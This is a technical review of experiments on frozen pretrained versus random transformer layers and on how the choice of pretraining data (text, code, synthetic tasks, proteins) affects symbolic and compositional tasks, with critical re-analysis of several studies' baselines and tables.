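Three of their seven tasks are symbolic. In bit memory, the model reads five random strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the copy. It must work out which string the damaged copy came from and fetch the missing bits. In bit XOR, it reads two strings of five bits and has to output, for each place, 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. ListOps asks for the value of expressions such as this one:

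`[ MAX 4 3 [ MIN 2 3 ] 1 0 ]`

The inner brackets are evaluated first. The smaller of 2 and 3 is 2, which leaves `[ MAX 4 3 2 1 0 ]`, and the largest of those digits is 4. The answer is always a single digit, but the benchmark's expressions run to hundreds of tokens, so the model has to keep track of which digits belong to which operation.

| Network | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
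| Frozen, pretrained on text | 100% | 100% | 38.4% |
| Frozen, random weights | 75.8% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Frozen, pretrained on bit memory | 100% | 100% | 35.4% |
| Frozen, pretrained on photographs | 100% | 100% | 37.4% |
| All layers trained from scratch | 100% | 100% | 38% |

The random network got 75.8% on bit memory, barely above the 75% a model would get by copying the visible half of the bits and guessing the hidden half, so it had learned almost nothing about finding the right string. The network pretrained on text finds the right string every time. Its attention weights are largest on the string that the damaged copy resembles, which is the kind of matching to expect if the argument for pretraining is right.

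The pretrained and random networks differ only in how fast they learn bit XOR. The pretrained one needed about 500 training steps and the random one about 20,000, or forty times as many. A network that Lu and colleagues had pretrained only on bit memory needed roughly 3,000 steps, about six times as many as the one pretrained on text. Pretraining on a toy task therefore gave most of the saving in steps that pretraining on text did.

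On ListOps, the pretrained network scores 4.1 points higher than the random one and converges in 2,000 steps instead of 6,000. Networks that learn nothing useful on ListOps score about 17%, presumably because some digits are more common as answers than others. A frozen random LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scores 17% on ListOps and 50% on XOR, which is chance. A transformer with random weights therefore achieves 17 of the 21 points that separate the pretrained GPT-2 from a network that learns nothing useful. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture accounts for most of the improvement.

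Pretraining on text did not ensure a high score on ListOps. BERT scored 38.3%, close to GPT-2's 38.4%, but T5 scored 15.4% and Longformer, a model built for long documents, scored 17.0%. Pretraining on other kinds of data also helped. A model with random weights scored 34.3%, and one pretrained on photographs scored 37.4%, which closed 76% of the gap between random weights and language pretraining. Pretraining on bit memory closed 27% of the gap.

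The other four tasks use images and proteins. Frozen layers pretrained on text scored higher than frozen random layers on handwritten digits (98.0% against 91.7%), small colour photographs (68.2% against 61.7%) and assigning a protein to one of 1,195 shapes (12.7% against 9.3%). Frozen layers pretrained on photographs did better than both on photographs (72.5%) but worse than both on proteins (7.5%).

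### Copying only the scale of the weights

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained weights matter only because of their size. They replaced each layer's weights with random ones of the same mean and standard deviation, then froze and trained the network as before.

| Task | Default random weights | Random weights at the pretrained scale | Pretrained on text | Share of the gap closed |
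| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit memory | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 91.7% | 97.2% | 98.0% | 87% |
| Protein shapes | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 50% |
| Photographs | 61.7% | 56.5% | 68.2% | −80% |
| Photographs, one grey pixel per token | 36.1% | 33.1% | 38.6% | −120% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that simply improving the initialisation cannot recover the benefit of language pretraining. Their conclusion holds for the photographs, where copying the scale of the pretrained weights made the network worse than default random weights. It doesn't hold as well for the symbolic tasks. Random weights of the right scale solve Bit Memory perfectly, although that task had looked like the clearest case of a matching operation learned from text. On ListOps, scale accounts for about three quarters of the gap between default random and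 pretrained weights. Wu and colleagues later found that scale explained a smaller but still sizeable share of the gap when the weights came from synthetic pretraining.

The scale of the random weights probably matters because it affects attention. GPT-2's default random weights are small, so the matching scores between tokens are all close to zero, and each token attends almost equally to every token it can see. A frozen network with such small weights mostly averages its input. Larger weights make the scores differ, and the trained input layer can learn to use those differences.

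Results from training different parts of the network fit this explanation. With frozen pretrained layers, training only the output layer gave 15% accuracy on ListOps. Also training the layer norms raised this to 36%, and adding the input layer and position embeddings raised it to 38%. With frozen random layers, the same steps gave 17%, 35% and 37%. On XOR, training the layer norms raised the random network's accuracy from 50% to 100%. Most of what the frozen layers can do seems to depend on training the layer norms, which control the size of each layer's inputs. But the layer norms have a separate multiplier for each of the 768 numbers in a vector, so they can also pick out useful directions.

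The 76% figure for ListOps depends heavily on which score is used for the random network. With all four parts trained, that network reached 37% in the breakdown just described, but what appears to be the same configuration reached 34.3% in the main comparison. If 37% is the better estimate, the gap is about 1.4 points and copying the scale closes less than a third of it. Lu and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the number of experiments, so their data don't show how much scores vary between runs. The bit-memory result is much more reliable because the gap there is 24 points.

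### Fewer layers

Lu and colleagues found the largest difference between pretrained and random layers on ListOps when they used only the first few layers of GPT-2. In that test, they left the input layer random and untrained, and trained only the output layer and the layer norms.

| Layers kept | Pretrained on text | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 35% |

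With two layers, the pretrained network performs nearly as well as it does with more, while the random network learns nothing. Lu and colleagues describe this as faster "mixing" of tokens, meaning that pretrained layers gather information from across the sequence in two layers and random ones need several more. When they trained only the output layer, a network with 12 pretrained layers reached 33% accuracy, while random networks reached 17% with either 12 or 24 layers.

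A 20-point difference is hard to explain as noise, and it is better evidence than the 4-point gap at full depth that the pretrained weights contain something useful. However, the depth test has no run with random weights at the pretrained scale. If small weights make a random layer average its input, larger random weights might mix tokens quickly too, so the test can't separate the effect of what the weights learned from the effect of their scale.

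### The re-test with tuned learning rates

Lu and colleagues also concluded that the frozen network matches one with all its layers trained from scratch. This conclusion has held up badly, for reasons that also apply to many other comparisons with untrained models.

They barely tuned the learning rate, using 0.001 for every task except proteins, which is high for training a whole transformer. When they also trained the attention layers at this rate, training diverged on handwritten digits and photographs, and ListOps accuracy fell from 38.4% to 36.8%. They noted that training more layers without adjusting the optimiser was suboptimal. The main results table also compared networks of different sizes. On photographs, a frozen 36-layer network scored 72.1% and a fully trained 3-layer network scored 70.3%, but a frozen 12-layer network scored only 68.2%. For ListOps, they took the from-scratch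 score from the paper that introduced the benchmark, which also used a 3-layer network.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the 12-layer GPT-2. For each kind of network, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best on separate validation data and averaged three runs.

They also found two faults in the ListOps data that the original code produced. The expressions are between 500 and 2,000 tokens long, and the code cut every one to 512. It also dropped the closing brackets, so a model could not tell where an inner list ended. For example, `[ MIN 4 3 [ MAX 2 3 ] 1 0 ]` equals 0, but if the inner list ran on to the end, the result would be 3. No model could have solved the task in that form, which helps to explain why every network in the original study stopped near 38%. With both faults fixed,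 Rothermel and colleagues got these scores:

| ListOps accuracy | Random weights | Pretrained on text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner layers frozen | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| All layers trained | 57.6% | 56.3% |

On ListOps, frozen pretrained layers beat frozen random ones by 7.2 points, with standard errors of 0.3, so pretraining does leave something in the inner layers that helps with this task. But training the whole network from random weights beat the frozen pretrained network by more than 11 points, and pretraining made no clear difference when every layer was trained. Frozen networks also lost to fully trained ones on the three image tasks. At the original learning rate of 0.001, the ranking was reversed, because that rate is just below the point where full training collapses. The four networks ranked differently on ListOps at each learning rate tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

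Their results also show that the threefold speedup Lu and colleagues reported holds only against a random network that is also frozen. The fully trained random network reached the frozen pretrained network's best ListOps score in about 100,000 steps, while the frozen network took 190,000. The frozen pretrained network also generalised worst of the four, scoring 52.2% on its training data and 46.4% on new expressions, against 58.1% and 57.5% for the fully trained random network. If language pretraining had left a preference for general rules over memorised examples, the gap between the frozen network's two scores should have been small.

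Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the bit tasks, which the models had solved perfectly. They also did not test random weights scaled to match the pretrained ones, so it remains unclear how much of the 7.2-point lead comes from learned structure and how much from larger weights.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Lu and colleagues found that a frozen random network could solve XOR, and Zhong and Andreas tested what else such networks can do. They froze the layer norms too, training only the token and position embeddings and the output layer. Their networks have two layers, and the main version has a width of 1,024. For decimal addition, it has about 104,000 trained parameters and 25 million random ones.

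Zhong and Andreas used four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers below 199 and subtracts 199 if the sum is 199 or more, so 150 + 100 gives 51. In retrieval, which is what induction heads do, it reads pairs such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4" followed by a letter such as "b", and must answer 2. In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers written with their digits in reverse order. In bracket balancing, it decides whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

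| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Bracket balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random network solves all four tasks. Its attention patterns in the retrieval task resemble induction heads. In the first layer, each value attends to the letter before it, and in the second, the final letter attends to the value to be retrieved. The trained embeddings for modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle, as those of fully trained networks do, which suggests that arithmetic depends partly on how a model represents numbers. Researchers have since tested that idea by transplanting number embeddings.

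Zhong and Andreas explain the result by what they call subspace selection. A random network of width 1,024 transforms its inputs in many different ways, depending on their direction. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into a few directions where the random layers happen to compute what the task requires. On modular addition, ten directions account for 64% of the variation after the first layer of the random network, compared with 22% in a fully trained network. On retrieval, however, the variation is more concentrated in the fully trained network.

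All three sets of embeddings contribute. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, no task reached near-perfect accuracy. Leaving the position vectors untrained reduced accuracy on decimal addition to 48.5%, and leaving the output layer untrained reduced accuracy on new pairs in modular addition to 1.2%.

There is also a mathematical argument for why this works. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that a random transformer made only of attention layers can, with probability 1, reproduce any smaller transformer of the same depth and number of heads exactly, if its width is large enough and one may choose its input embedding freely. The embedding then acts like a program that the fixed network runs. For a target with L layers, H heads (more than one), head size d and input vectors of length d_in, a width of

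2H(H^L − 1) ÷ (H − 1) × d + H^L × d_in

is enough. For two layers, two heads, d = 8 and d_in = 16, that comes to 96 + 64 = 160. For a target with GPT-2's 12 layers, 12 heads, head size of 64 and width of 768, it comes to about eight quadrillion. Liu and colleagues also show that any construction that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width above H^(L/2), which for 12 layers and 12 heads is about 3 million. The proof concerns what an embedding could do, and whether training would find it is a separate matter. They found that it did on bracket balancing and on a retrieval task with several steps.

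#### What random networks change about the baseline

A transformer with random, frozen inner layers can learn to add. A language model that learns to add with its inner layers frozen therefore does not show that training on text taught it anything about addition. Evidence that pretraining helps has to come from comparing the two, and on some tasks they reach the same final accuracy.

These results do not rule out a benefit from pretraining, because Zhong and Andreas did not test sample efficiency. For three of their four tasks they generated fresh examples throughout training, 10 million in all, and for modular addition they trained on 95% of all possible pairs. A random network that finds the right directions after 10 million examples may still be far from them after 10,000, the most that Madasu and Srivastava used. The fortyfold difference in steps on XOR suggests that pretrained layers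 make those directions much easier to find.

Random networks also fall short in several ways that pretraining might repair:

- They need to be wide. At width 16 a fully trained network still manages modular addition (97.2%), and a random one does not (1.3%). When Zhong and Andreas trained random networks of width 512 to imitate the outputs of another transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32.
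- They store little. On a table of 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5% and a random one 4.5%. The random one has fewer trained parameters, but it also stored less in each of them, 0.41 bits against 2.88.
- They are poor at language. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trained parameters did roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical, but the stories made little sense.
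- They get worse with depth, at least on addition. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that random transformers with trained embeddings added ten-digit numbers perfectly with 2 layers, but only 23.5% of the time with 8 layers and 22.9% with 16. The vectors for different tokens become more and more alike as they pass through random layers, until the output layer can no longer tell them apart.

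The point about depth complicates the comparison in the frozen GPT-2 study, whose random baseline had 12 layers at the default scale. On ListOps, Lu and colleagues found that random layers did better as they added more, up to at least six, so depth can't have only hurt the baseline there. But a random network with the best depth and scale for each task would be a stronger baseline than the one they used.

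Dong and colleagues also help to identify which tasks could benefit from pretrained attention. They built a transformer in which each token takes a fixed random mixture of the others, whatever the tokens are, and trained only the rest of the network. It matched an ordinary transformer on decimal and modular addition (100% accuracy) and bracket balancing (96%), but reached only 11% on retrieval. When they instead let attention depend on the tokens but froze the random weights that compute the matching scores, retrieval rose to 97%. So a model can learn addition without attention that compares tokens, though pretrained matching operations might still speed up learning. Retrieval requires such comparisons, and bit memory and palindromes presumably do too, so one would expect pretraining to help most on these tasks.

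### Frozen layers from newer language models

Later studies have tested frozen layers from much larger language models, mostly on non-symbolic tasks. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) inserted one frozen block from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA near the end of networks for images, video and the prediction of traffic movements. The gains were small but fairly consistent. On a standard image benchmark, a mid-sized network's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 80.7%. This design can't show that the frozen block does the computation, because the layers before it are trained on the task and can pass information between positions.

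*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), by a single independent researcher, is the closest successor to the frozen GPT-2 study on symbolic tasks. Bektursun froze six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a language model with 31 billion parameters, and trained small layers around them on bit strings. He or she compared this model with a frozen random transformer and a small transformer trained from scratch. The table shows the percentage of bits wrong at length 30, where guessing gives 50%.

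| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random transformer | Small transformer trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associative recall (retrieving a stored item) | 5% | not reported | 43% |
| Copying a string | 18–19% | 28–31% | 7% |
| Cellular automaton | 25–26% | 47–49% | 16% |
| Addition in binary | 21% | 38% | not reported |
| Nested brackets | 2.7% | not reported | 0.1% |

In the cellular automaton task, each new bit is the XOR of two neighbours in the row above. At length 20, the longest in training, frozen Gemma got almost every bit right and the small transformer got 2% wrong, but at length 30 the small transformer was more accurate.

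Frozen Gemma beats the random transformer in every comparison Bektursun made. It also clearly beats a transformer of about 6 million parameters trained from scratch on associative recall, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies retrieval. But it loses to that transformer on copying, the operation researchers have documented best in language models. Part of Gemma's lead on recall may come from a weak baseline. Bektursun tried only two learning rates for the small transformer, which learned recall at length 4 but performed at chance from length 8 onwards, while Zhong and Andreas got perfect retrieval from small transformers with up to 30 pairs.

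Bektursun also looked for a direct link between reading English and handling bits. For each of the 192 attention heads in the six layers, he or she measured how strongly the head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences, and how much the error on four of the bit tasks rises when the head is switched off. Five heads were among the two most important for at least one task, and four of those five were also among the 38 heads that matched English words most strongly. This would happen by chance about six times in a thousand. The overlap is some evidence, of a kind accuracy scores alone cannot provide, that heads which match words in text also match bits. The link is loose, however. With only those four heads active, accuracy on every task fell to chance, and switching off all four barely raised the error on recall, from 5% to 7%, so other heads can evidently do the same job.

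The random transformer in this study has the same weakness as the one in the frozen GPT-2 study. It has six layers and uses GPT-2's default scale. Dong and colleagues found that random networks with eight layers already fail at addition. Bektursun also did not test random weights with Gemma's own mean and standard deviation. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of control removed the whole gap on bit memory.

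## Experiments that replace the pretraining text

BERT learns to recognise palindromes after pretraining on English, but a copy without pretraining does not. This comparison doesn't show which properties of the English text helped. To find out, researchers keep the network and the task fixed and change the pretraining data. They sort the words of every sentence alphabetically, replace English with Chinese or Python, or generate the data with a short program. If the model still does as well after such a change, the benefit did not depend on whatever the change removed.

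### From children's stories to invented words

Madasu and Srivastava tried 13 kinds of pretraining data on their number and string tasks. For ten of them, they pretrained BERT and DeBERTa themselves, by masked-word training:

- Ordinary English: a million short sentences from SNLI (a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another), 500,000 film and television reviews, or 100,000 children's stories of five sentences each.
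- The SNLI sentences and the reviews again, with the words of each sentence either sorted alphabetically or shuffled.
- 30,000 real words drawn at random, either with the frequencies of natural language, where a few words are very common and most are rare, or all equally often.
- Invented words of three lower-case letters, drawn at random.

The other three were existing models: Multilingual BERT, trained on text in 102 languages that is 21% English; Chinese BERT; and CodeBERT, trained on six programming languages. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Scores marked with the same letter come from identical columns of results.

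| Pretraining data | BERT | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI sentences | 91% | 87% |
| SNLI, words sorted | 88% | 87% |
| SNLI, words shuffled | 89% | 89% |
| Reviews | 91% | 86% |
| Reviews, words sorted | 92% (a) | 91% |
| Reviews, words shuffled | 92% (a) | 90% |
| Children's stories | 92% (a) | 85% |
| 102 languages | 94% (b) | 93% |
| Chinese | 94% (b) | not tested |
| Computer code | 97% | not tested |
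| Random real words, natural frequencies | 94% (b) | 87% |
| Random real words, equal frequencies | 85% (c) | 85% (c) |
| Invented words | 64% (d) | 64% (d) |
| None (random weights) | 64% | 78% |

Some of these figures must be wrong. According to them, BERT does almost as well after pretraining on alphabetised sentences as on ordinary ones, better after random words than after real reviews, and best after code, while only invented words give no improvement.

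#### The identical columns

Madasu and Srivastava report average accuracy for each kind of data, in whole percentages, at 15 training-set sizes from 10 to 10,000 examples. In the BERT table, the columns for sorted reviews, shuffled reviews and children's stories are identical. So are the columns for 102 languages, Chinese and random words with natural frequencies. The column for equally frequent words is the same in the BERT and DeBERTa tables, and so is the column for invented words. Separate training runs do not agree this closely. The untrained BERT's accuracy falls from 64% to 59% and returns to 64% between 7,000 and 10,000 examples, so different models ought to differ by a point or two somewhere.

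The most likely cause is a copying mistake made while assembling the tables. An appendix gives a p-value for each kind of data, and these differ between columns that are identical in the main table, which suggests that separate results once existed. But the p-values also look unreliable, because the one for equally frequent words is 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ for both networks, even though the untrained BERT scored 64% and the untrained DeBERTa 78%. Madasu and Srivastava did not correct the columns in the published conference version.

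The captions and the main text differ on which six tasks the averages cover. The captions list palindromes, anagrams, isograms, tautonyms, mean and median. The main text replaces anagrams and mean with plain arithmetic and matching a number to "odd" or "even". The captions must be right, because every model failed at plain arithmetic. A model that scored 10% on arithmetic and 100% on the other five tasks would average 85%, and most of the pretrained models averaged more than that.

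#### Which conclusions survive

Most of the conclusions can be checked against columns that there is no reason to doubt. Pretraining on ordinary English helped whatever its subject. BERT reached 91% after pretraining on either SNLI or reviews, compared with 64% from random weights. DeBERTa gained only seven to nine points, because its randomly initialized version scored much higher than BERT's. Word order hardly mattered either. Sorting or shuffling the words in the SNLI sentences lowered BERT's accuracy by two or three points and did not lower DeBERTa's. DeBERTa did better with scrambled reviews than with readable ones.

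Random real words also help, since DeBERTa scored 87% after pretraining on them. The claim that they beat real reviews by three points for BERT is unsupported, because it depends on one of the duplicated columns. Invented words made no difference if their column belongs to BERT, and left the model 14 points worse than no pretraining if it belongs to DeBERTa. The claim about Chinese is also unsupported, because its only column is one of the three identical ones and DeBERTa has no Chinese version.

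The code column stands out at smaller training sizes too. With 1,280 examples, CodeBERT already scored 92%, against 60% for the BERT pretrained on SNLI. But CodeBERT is a released model, and the amount of pretraining may account for much of its lead. Madasu and Srivastava's own pretraining runs took about ten GPU-hours each, and the makers of a released model normally use far more. CodeBERT also doesn't test code without English, since its developers describe it as a model for "programming and natural languages". The tokenizer may matter as well. The BERT version that Madasu and Srivastava used converts capitals to lower case, so it cannot tell "W" from "w", although the letter tasks use both. A ready-made model that keeps capitals would have an advantage unrelated to its pretraining data.

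In a text of random words, no word gives any hint about its neighbours. Madasu and Srivastava suggest that such text still helps because the model learns from the internal structure of real words. BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so a model can often guess a hidden piece from the visible ones. To do that, it has to look at nearby positions and learn which groups of letters go together. Invented three-letter words, drawn independently, contain almost nothing a model can learn to predict. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by drawing only words that are a single token.

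The result on word order agrees with earlier work on language tasks. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports pretraining on sentences with scrambled word order, and attributes most of the success of masked-word training to statistics about which words occur together. Scrambling a sentence preserves these statistics, so it is a much milder change than it looks.

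### SCAN and COGS

Two benchmarks that turn English into formal expressions allow a similar test with larger models. In SCAN, a model translates commands into sequences of actions, so "turn left twice" becomes `LTURN LTURN`. Each of its seven versions holds back certain combinations for the test. In the "add jump" version, for example, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the test uses longer commands that include it. In COGS, a model translates sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas that identify who ate and what was eaten. The test uses familiar words and phrases in roles they did not have in training.

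In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) took models with very different pretraining, fine-tuned them on both benchmarks, and compared them with copies that had not been pretrained. T5 was pretrained on mostly English web text, and mT5 on text in 101 languages, less than 5% of it English. A smaller model was trained only to translate German into French. CodeT5 was pretrained mostly on programming languages, and another version of T5 on protein sequences.

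| Parameters | Pretraining data | SCAN (average of seven versions) | COGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 million | none | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| 74 million | German–French translation | 70.6% | 83.4% |
| 220 million | none | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| 220 million | English | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| 220 million | 101 languages | 56.1% | 83.4% |
| 220 million | mostly code | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| 220 million | proteins | 32.5% | 16.1% |
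| 3 billion | none | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| 3 billion | English | 76.3% | 84.1% |
| 3 billion | 101 languages | 74.7% | 84.6% |
| 3 billion | proteins | 28.9% | 0.0% |

Pretraining on code and on every kind of human language tested helped, even though both benchmarks use English inputs. Pretraining on proteins hurt in three of the four comparisons. The exception was SCAN at three billion parameters, where the model without pretraining scored only 3.3%, which left little room for a lower score.

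The scores of the models trained from scratch weaken the SCAN result overall. These models got worse as they got larger, and Orhan did not search for better training settings. The best of them, with 74 million parameters, outscored the mid-sized model pretrained on 101 languages and came within seven points of the mid-sized models pretrained on English and on code. Orhan also cites work in which changes to the scale of the embeddings and the handling of positions greatly improved transformers trained from scratch. The case for pretraining is stronger on COGS, where all the models pretrained on language or code beat the best model trained from scratch by about 20 points.

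Orhan's models also have nearly identical COGS scores, between 82.6% and 84.6%, whatever their pretraining data and size. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) offer a likely reason. The COGS test includes cases where a known word takes a new role and cases where a known phrase structure appears in a new place. Models of a few hundred million parameters get around 90% of the first kind right and almost none of the second. Orhan's models probably have the same limitation. If so, pretraining on any language or on code taught them to treat a word like other words of its kind, but not to build new structures.

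The English and code models have almost the same average accuracy on SCAN but do well on different problems. At 220 million parameters, pretraining on English raised accuracy on "add jump" from 0% to 93.6%, while pretraining on code raised it to 5.2% and pretraining on 101 languages to 9.7%. In the version that holds back "around right", code did best, with 62.1% against 38.4% for English and 18.1% for no pretraining. On a version that holds back uses of "turn left", English pretraining lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 55.2%. The German–French model's accuracy on "add jump" rose from 2.9% to 62.7% without any English pretraining, so knowing from English that "jump" is a verb like "walk" probably doesn't fully explain the gains on that test.

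Orhan's preferred explanation for the protein models' failure is vocabulary size, since protein sequences use a small alphabet of amino acids, whereas the other models all learned large vocabularies. But Orhan also had to give the protein models an English tokenizer and train their token embeddings from scratch, while the other models kept their pretrained embeddings. This difference could also explain the failure, and a run with T5's embeddings reset in the same way would have distinguished between the two explanations. The difference between proteins and natural language cannot fully explain the failure, since pretraining on photographs had helped Lu and colleagues' frozen GPT-2-style network on ListOps.

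### Synthetic tasks in place of text

Except for the random words, all the pretraining data discussed so far came from people or nature. Wu and colleagues instead pretrained a small T5 with 60 million parameters on artificial tasks that a short program can generate, and measured how much of the benefit of pretraining on text remained.

The task that worked best, LIME, consists of puzzles built from a rule, a list of substitutions and a result:

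- Rule: `A * A + B = C`
- Substitutions: `A` becomes `a`, `B` becomes `b`, `C` becomes `d + e`
- Result: `a * a + b = d + e`

The model receives two of the three and has to write the third. The program draws new symbols from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for every puzzle, so the model can't memorise what a symbol stands for and has to look each one up in the input and copy what it finds.

The other task, Set, is simpler still. The model repeats its input but leaves out any token that has already appeared, so `a a c b a b` becomes `a c b`.

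Wu and colleagues generated a million examples of each pretraining task and trained until the model got over 99% of tokens right, which took 30,000 steps for LIME and 10,000 for Set. T5's pretraining on web text took 524,000 steps. They then fine-tuned all the models on six tasks: summarising news articles, turning requests to a digital assistant into commands, turning questions into database queries, reading comprehension, translating Java into C#, and retrosynthesis (predicting which chemicals would react to form a given product).

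The table shows what share of the gap between random weights and pretraining on text was closed. The LIME column marked "reported" gives the headline figures. The other columns use five-run averages from Wu and colleagues' appendix, except that the last column uses single runs for database queries, code translation and retrosynthesis.

| Task | LIME, reported | LIME, five runs | Set, five runs | Random weights with Set's statistics |
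| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation | 85% | 85% | 82% | 62% |
| Assistant commands | 83% | 83% | 78% | 68% |
| Database queries | 86% | 89% | 85% | 66% |
| Reading comprehension | 55% | 55% | 52% | 25% |
| Code translation | 43% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Retrosynthesis | 49% | 38% | 33% | −7% |

On average over the six tasks, LIME is reported to give 67% of the benefit of text pretraining, and Set 65%. Recalculated from the five-run scores, both averages are about 61%. Nearly all the change comes from code translation and retrosynthesis, the two tasks furthest from ordinary language. On code translation, LIME raised accuracy from 57.6% to 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, so the 43% reported for that task is mostly noise. Text pretraining raised accuracy by 3.6 points on code translation and 4.5 points on retrosynthesis. These gains are small, but they are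 larger than the noise and larger than any gain from the synthetic tasks on these two tasks. The evidence that a synthetic task can replace text is weak for tasks like these.

It is much better on the language tasks, especially those where the output reuses much of the input. A model that can pick out tokens and copy them has an advantage when writing a summary or a command that repeats names from the request. Wu and colleagues also pretrained a model to copy its input unchanged, which closed 46% of the gap on average. On reading comprehension, copying alone closed only about 15% of the gap, while Set closed about half. Unlike plain copying, Set requires the model to compare tokens before it decides what to copy, and finding an answer in a passage presumably requires something similar. This indirectly supports the idea that comparison is one of the reusable operations.

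Wu and colleagues also pretrained the model on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps, the same number as for Set. This closed 77% of the gap, more than either synthetic task did, so a small amount of real text taught the model something that a million puzzles did not.

#### Copying only the statistics of the weights

Part of the benefit of synthetic pretraining comes from the scale of the weights, and the last column of the table shows how much on each task. Random weights with the same means and standard deviations as the Set-pretrained weights closed over 60% of the gap on summarisation and on both kinds of query. They closed a quarter of it on reading comprehension, but the results varied widely between runs. Random weights with LIME's statistics had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on that task. Random weights did not help on retrosynthesis.

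Wu and colleagues then tested which weight statistics matter. Matching only the scale of each weight matrix, not its mean, worked just as well. Using a single scale for the whole network mostly failed. With LIME's overall scale, the summarisation score fell to 15.5, below the 18.9 of ordinary random weights. The layer norms in front of the attention layers had the largest effect. T5 starts their multipliers at 1.0, and after synthetic pretraining most layers had values below 0.4. When Wu and colleagues set all these multipliers to 0.2 and left every other weight at its default, the summarisation score rose from 18.9 to 28.2 and accuracy on assistant commands rose from 38.6% to 56.4%. Text pretraining reached 35.8 and 81.0%. Scores on code translation and retrosynthesis barely changed.

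Lower multipliers probably help by keeping attention from concentrating on a single token. The frozen GPT-2 networks with default random weights seemed to have the opposite problem. Pretraining seems to adjust the scale up or down as needed. A researcher could make either correction by hand, without pretraining data, and a baseline trained from random weights should include it.

### Code in the pretraining mix

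Orhan compared finished models that differ in many ways besides their data, as did Madasu and Srivastava. Petty and colleagues instead pretrained their own models, each with about 374 million parameters, on controlled mixtures of English web text and source code from public GitHub repositories. They trained five models per mixture. In one series, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced between 0 and 90% of the English. In the other, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus added code, which made up as much as half the total. Because the added code also made training longer, Petty and colleagues trained English-only models on the same total numbers of tokens for comparison.

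They fine-tuned the models on COGS, on a variant called COGS-vf with a simpler output format, and on rewriting active English sentences as passive ones. They also tested the models on BigBench, a large collection of questions, without fine-tuning. For each task they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives each slope as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no code to all code. The series with added code stopped at 50%, so the measured change there was about half the amount shown.

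| Task | Fixed total | Code added to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COGS-vf, new structures | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| COGS, known words in new roles | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| COGS, new structures | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Arithmetic, one digit | +6.2 | +17.2 |
| Arithmetic, five digits | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Active to passive sentences | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Shared word part (*pyre*, *antipyretic*) | −9.3 | −4.9 |
| Reasoning about a fantasy story | −4.7 | −6.2 |

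Code in the pretraining text helped with formal outputs and arithmetic, and hurt with tasks about English or facts, such as questions about implied meaning or general knowledge. The clearest gain was on new structures in COGS-vf. Longer training cannot explain it, because the English-only models got slightly worse with more text. To check whether code had merely taught the models to write well-formed formulas, Petty and colleagues counted outputs with balanced brackets. Code made almost no difference to that count, but the models with more code were better at working out which noun belongs to which verb.

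The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because the questions are multiple choice and some of the wrong answers are easy to reject. The options for 68,824 × 42,716 include "banana", "house" and five numbers, most of which have the wrong order of magnitude or the wrong last digit. A model could improve its score considerably by learning roughly how large a product should be. When the total amount of training data was fixed, accuracy peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall. For the series with added code, Petty and colleagues give no English-only slopes for arithmetic, so some of the larger gains there may come from longer training.

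The design also explains part of the decline on passive sentences in the models with added code, because accuracy on that task fell in the English-only series too as training got longer, at a rate of about 19 points. Across the multiple-choice BigBench tasks, with the total amount of training data held fixed, the average slope did not differ significantly from what shuffled data would give (p = 0.10). The slopes did vary more than chance would produce, and the top quarter was clearly higher than in shuffled data. More code made models better at some tasks and worse at others, and the net effect is uncertain.

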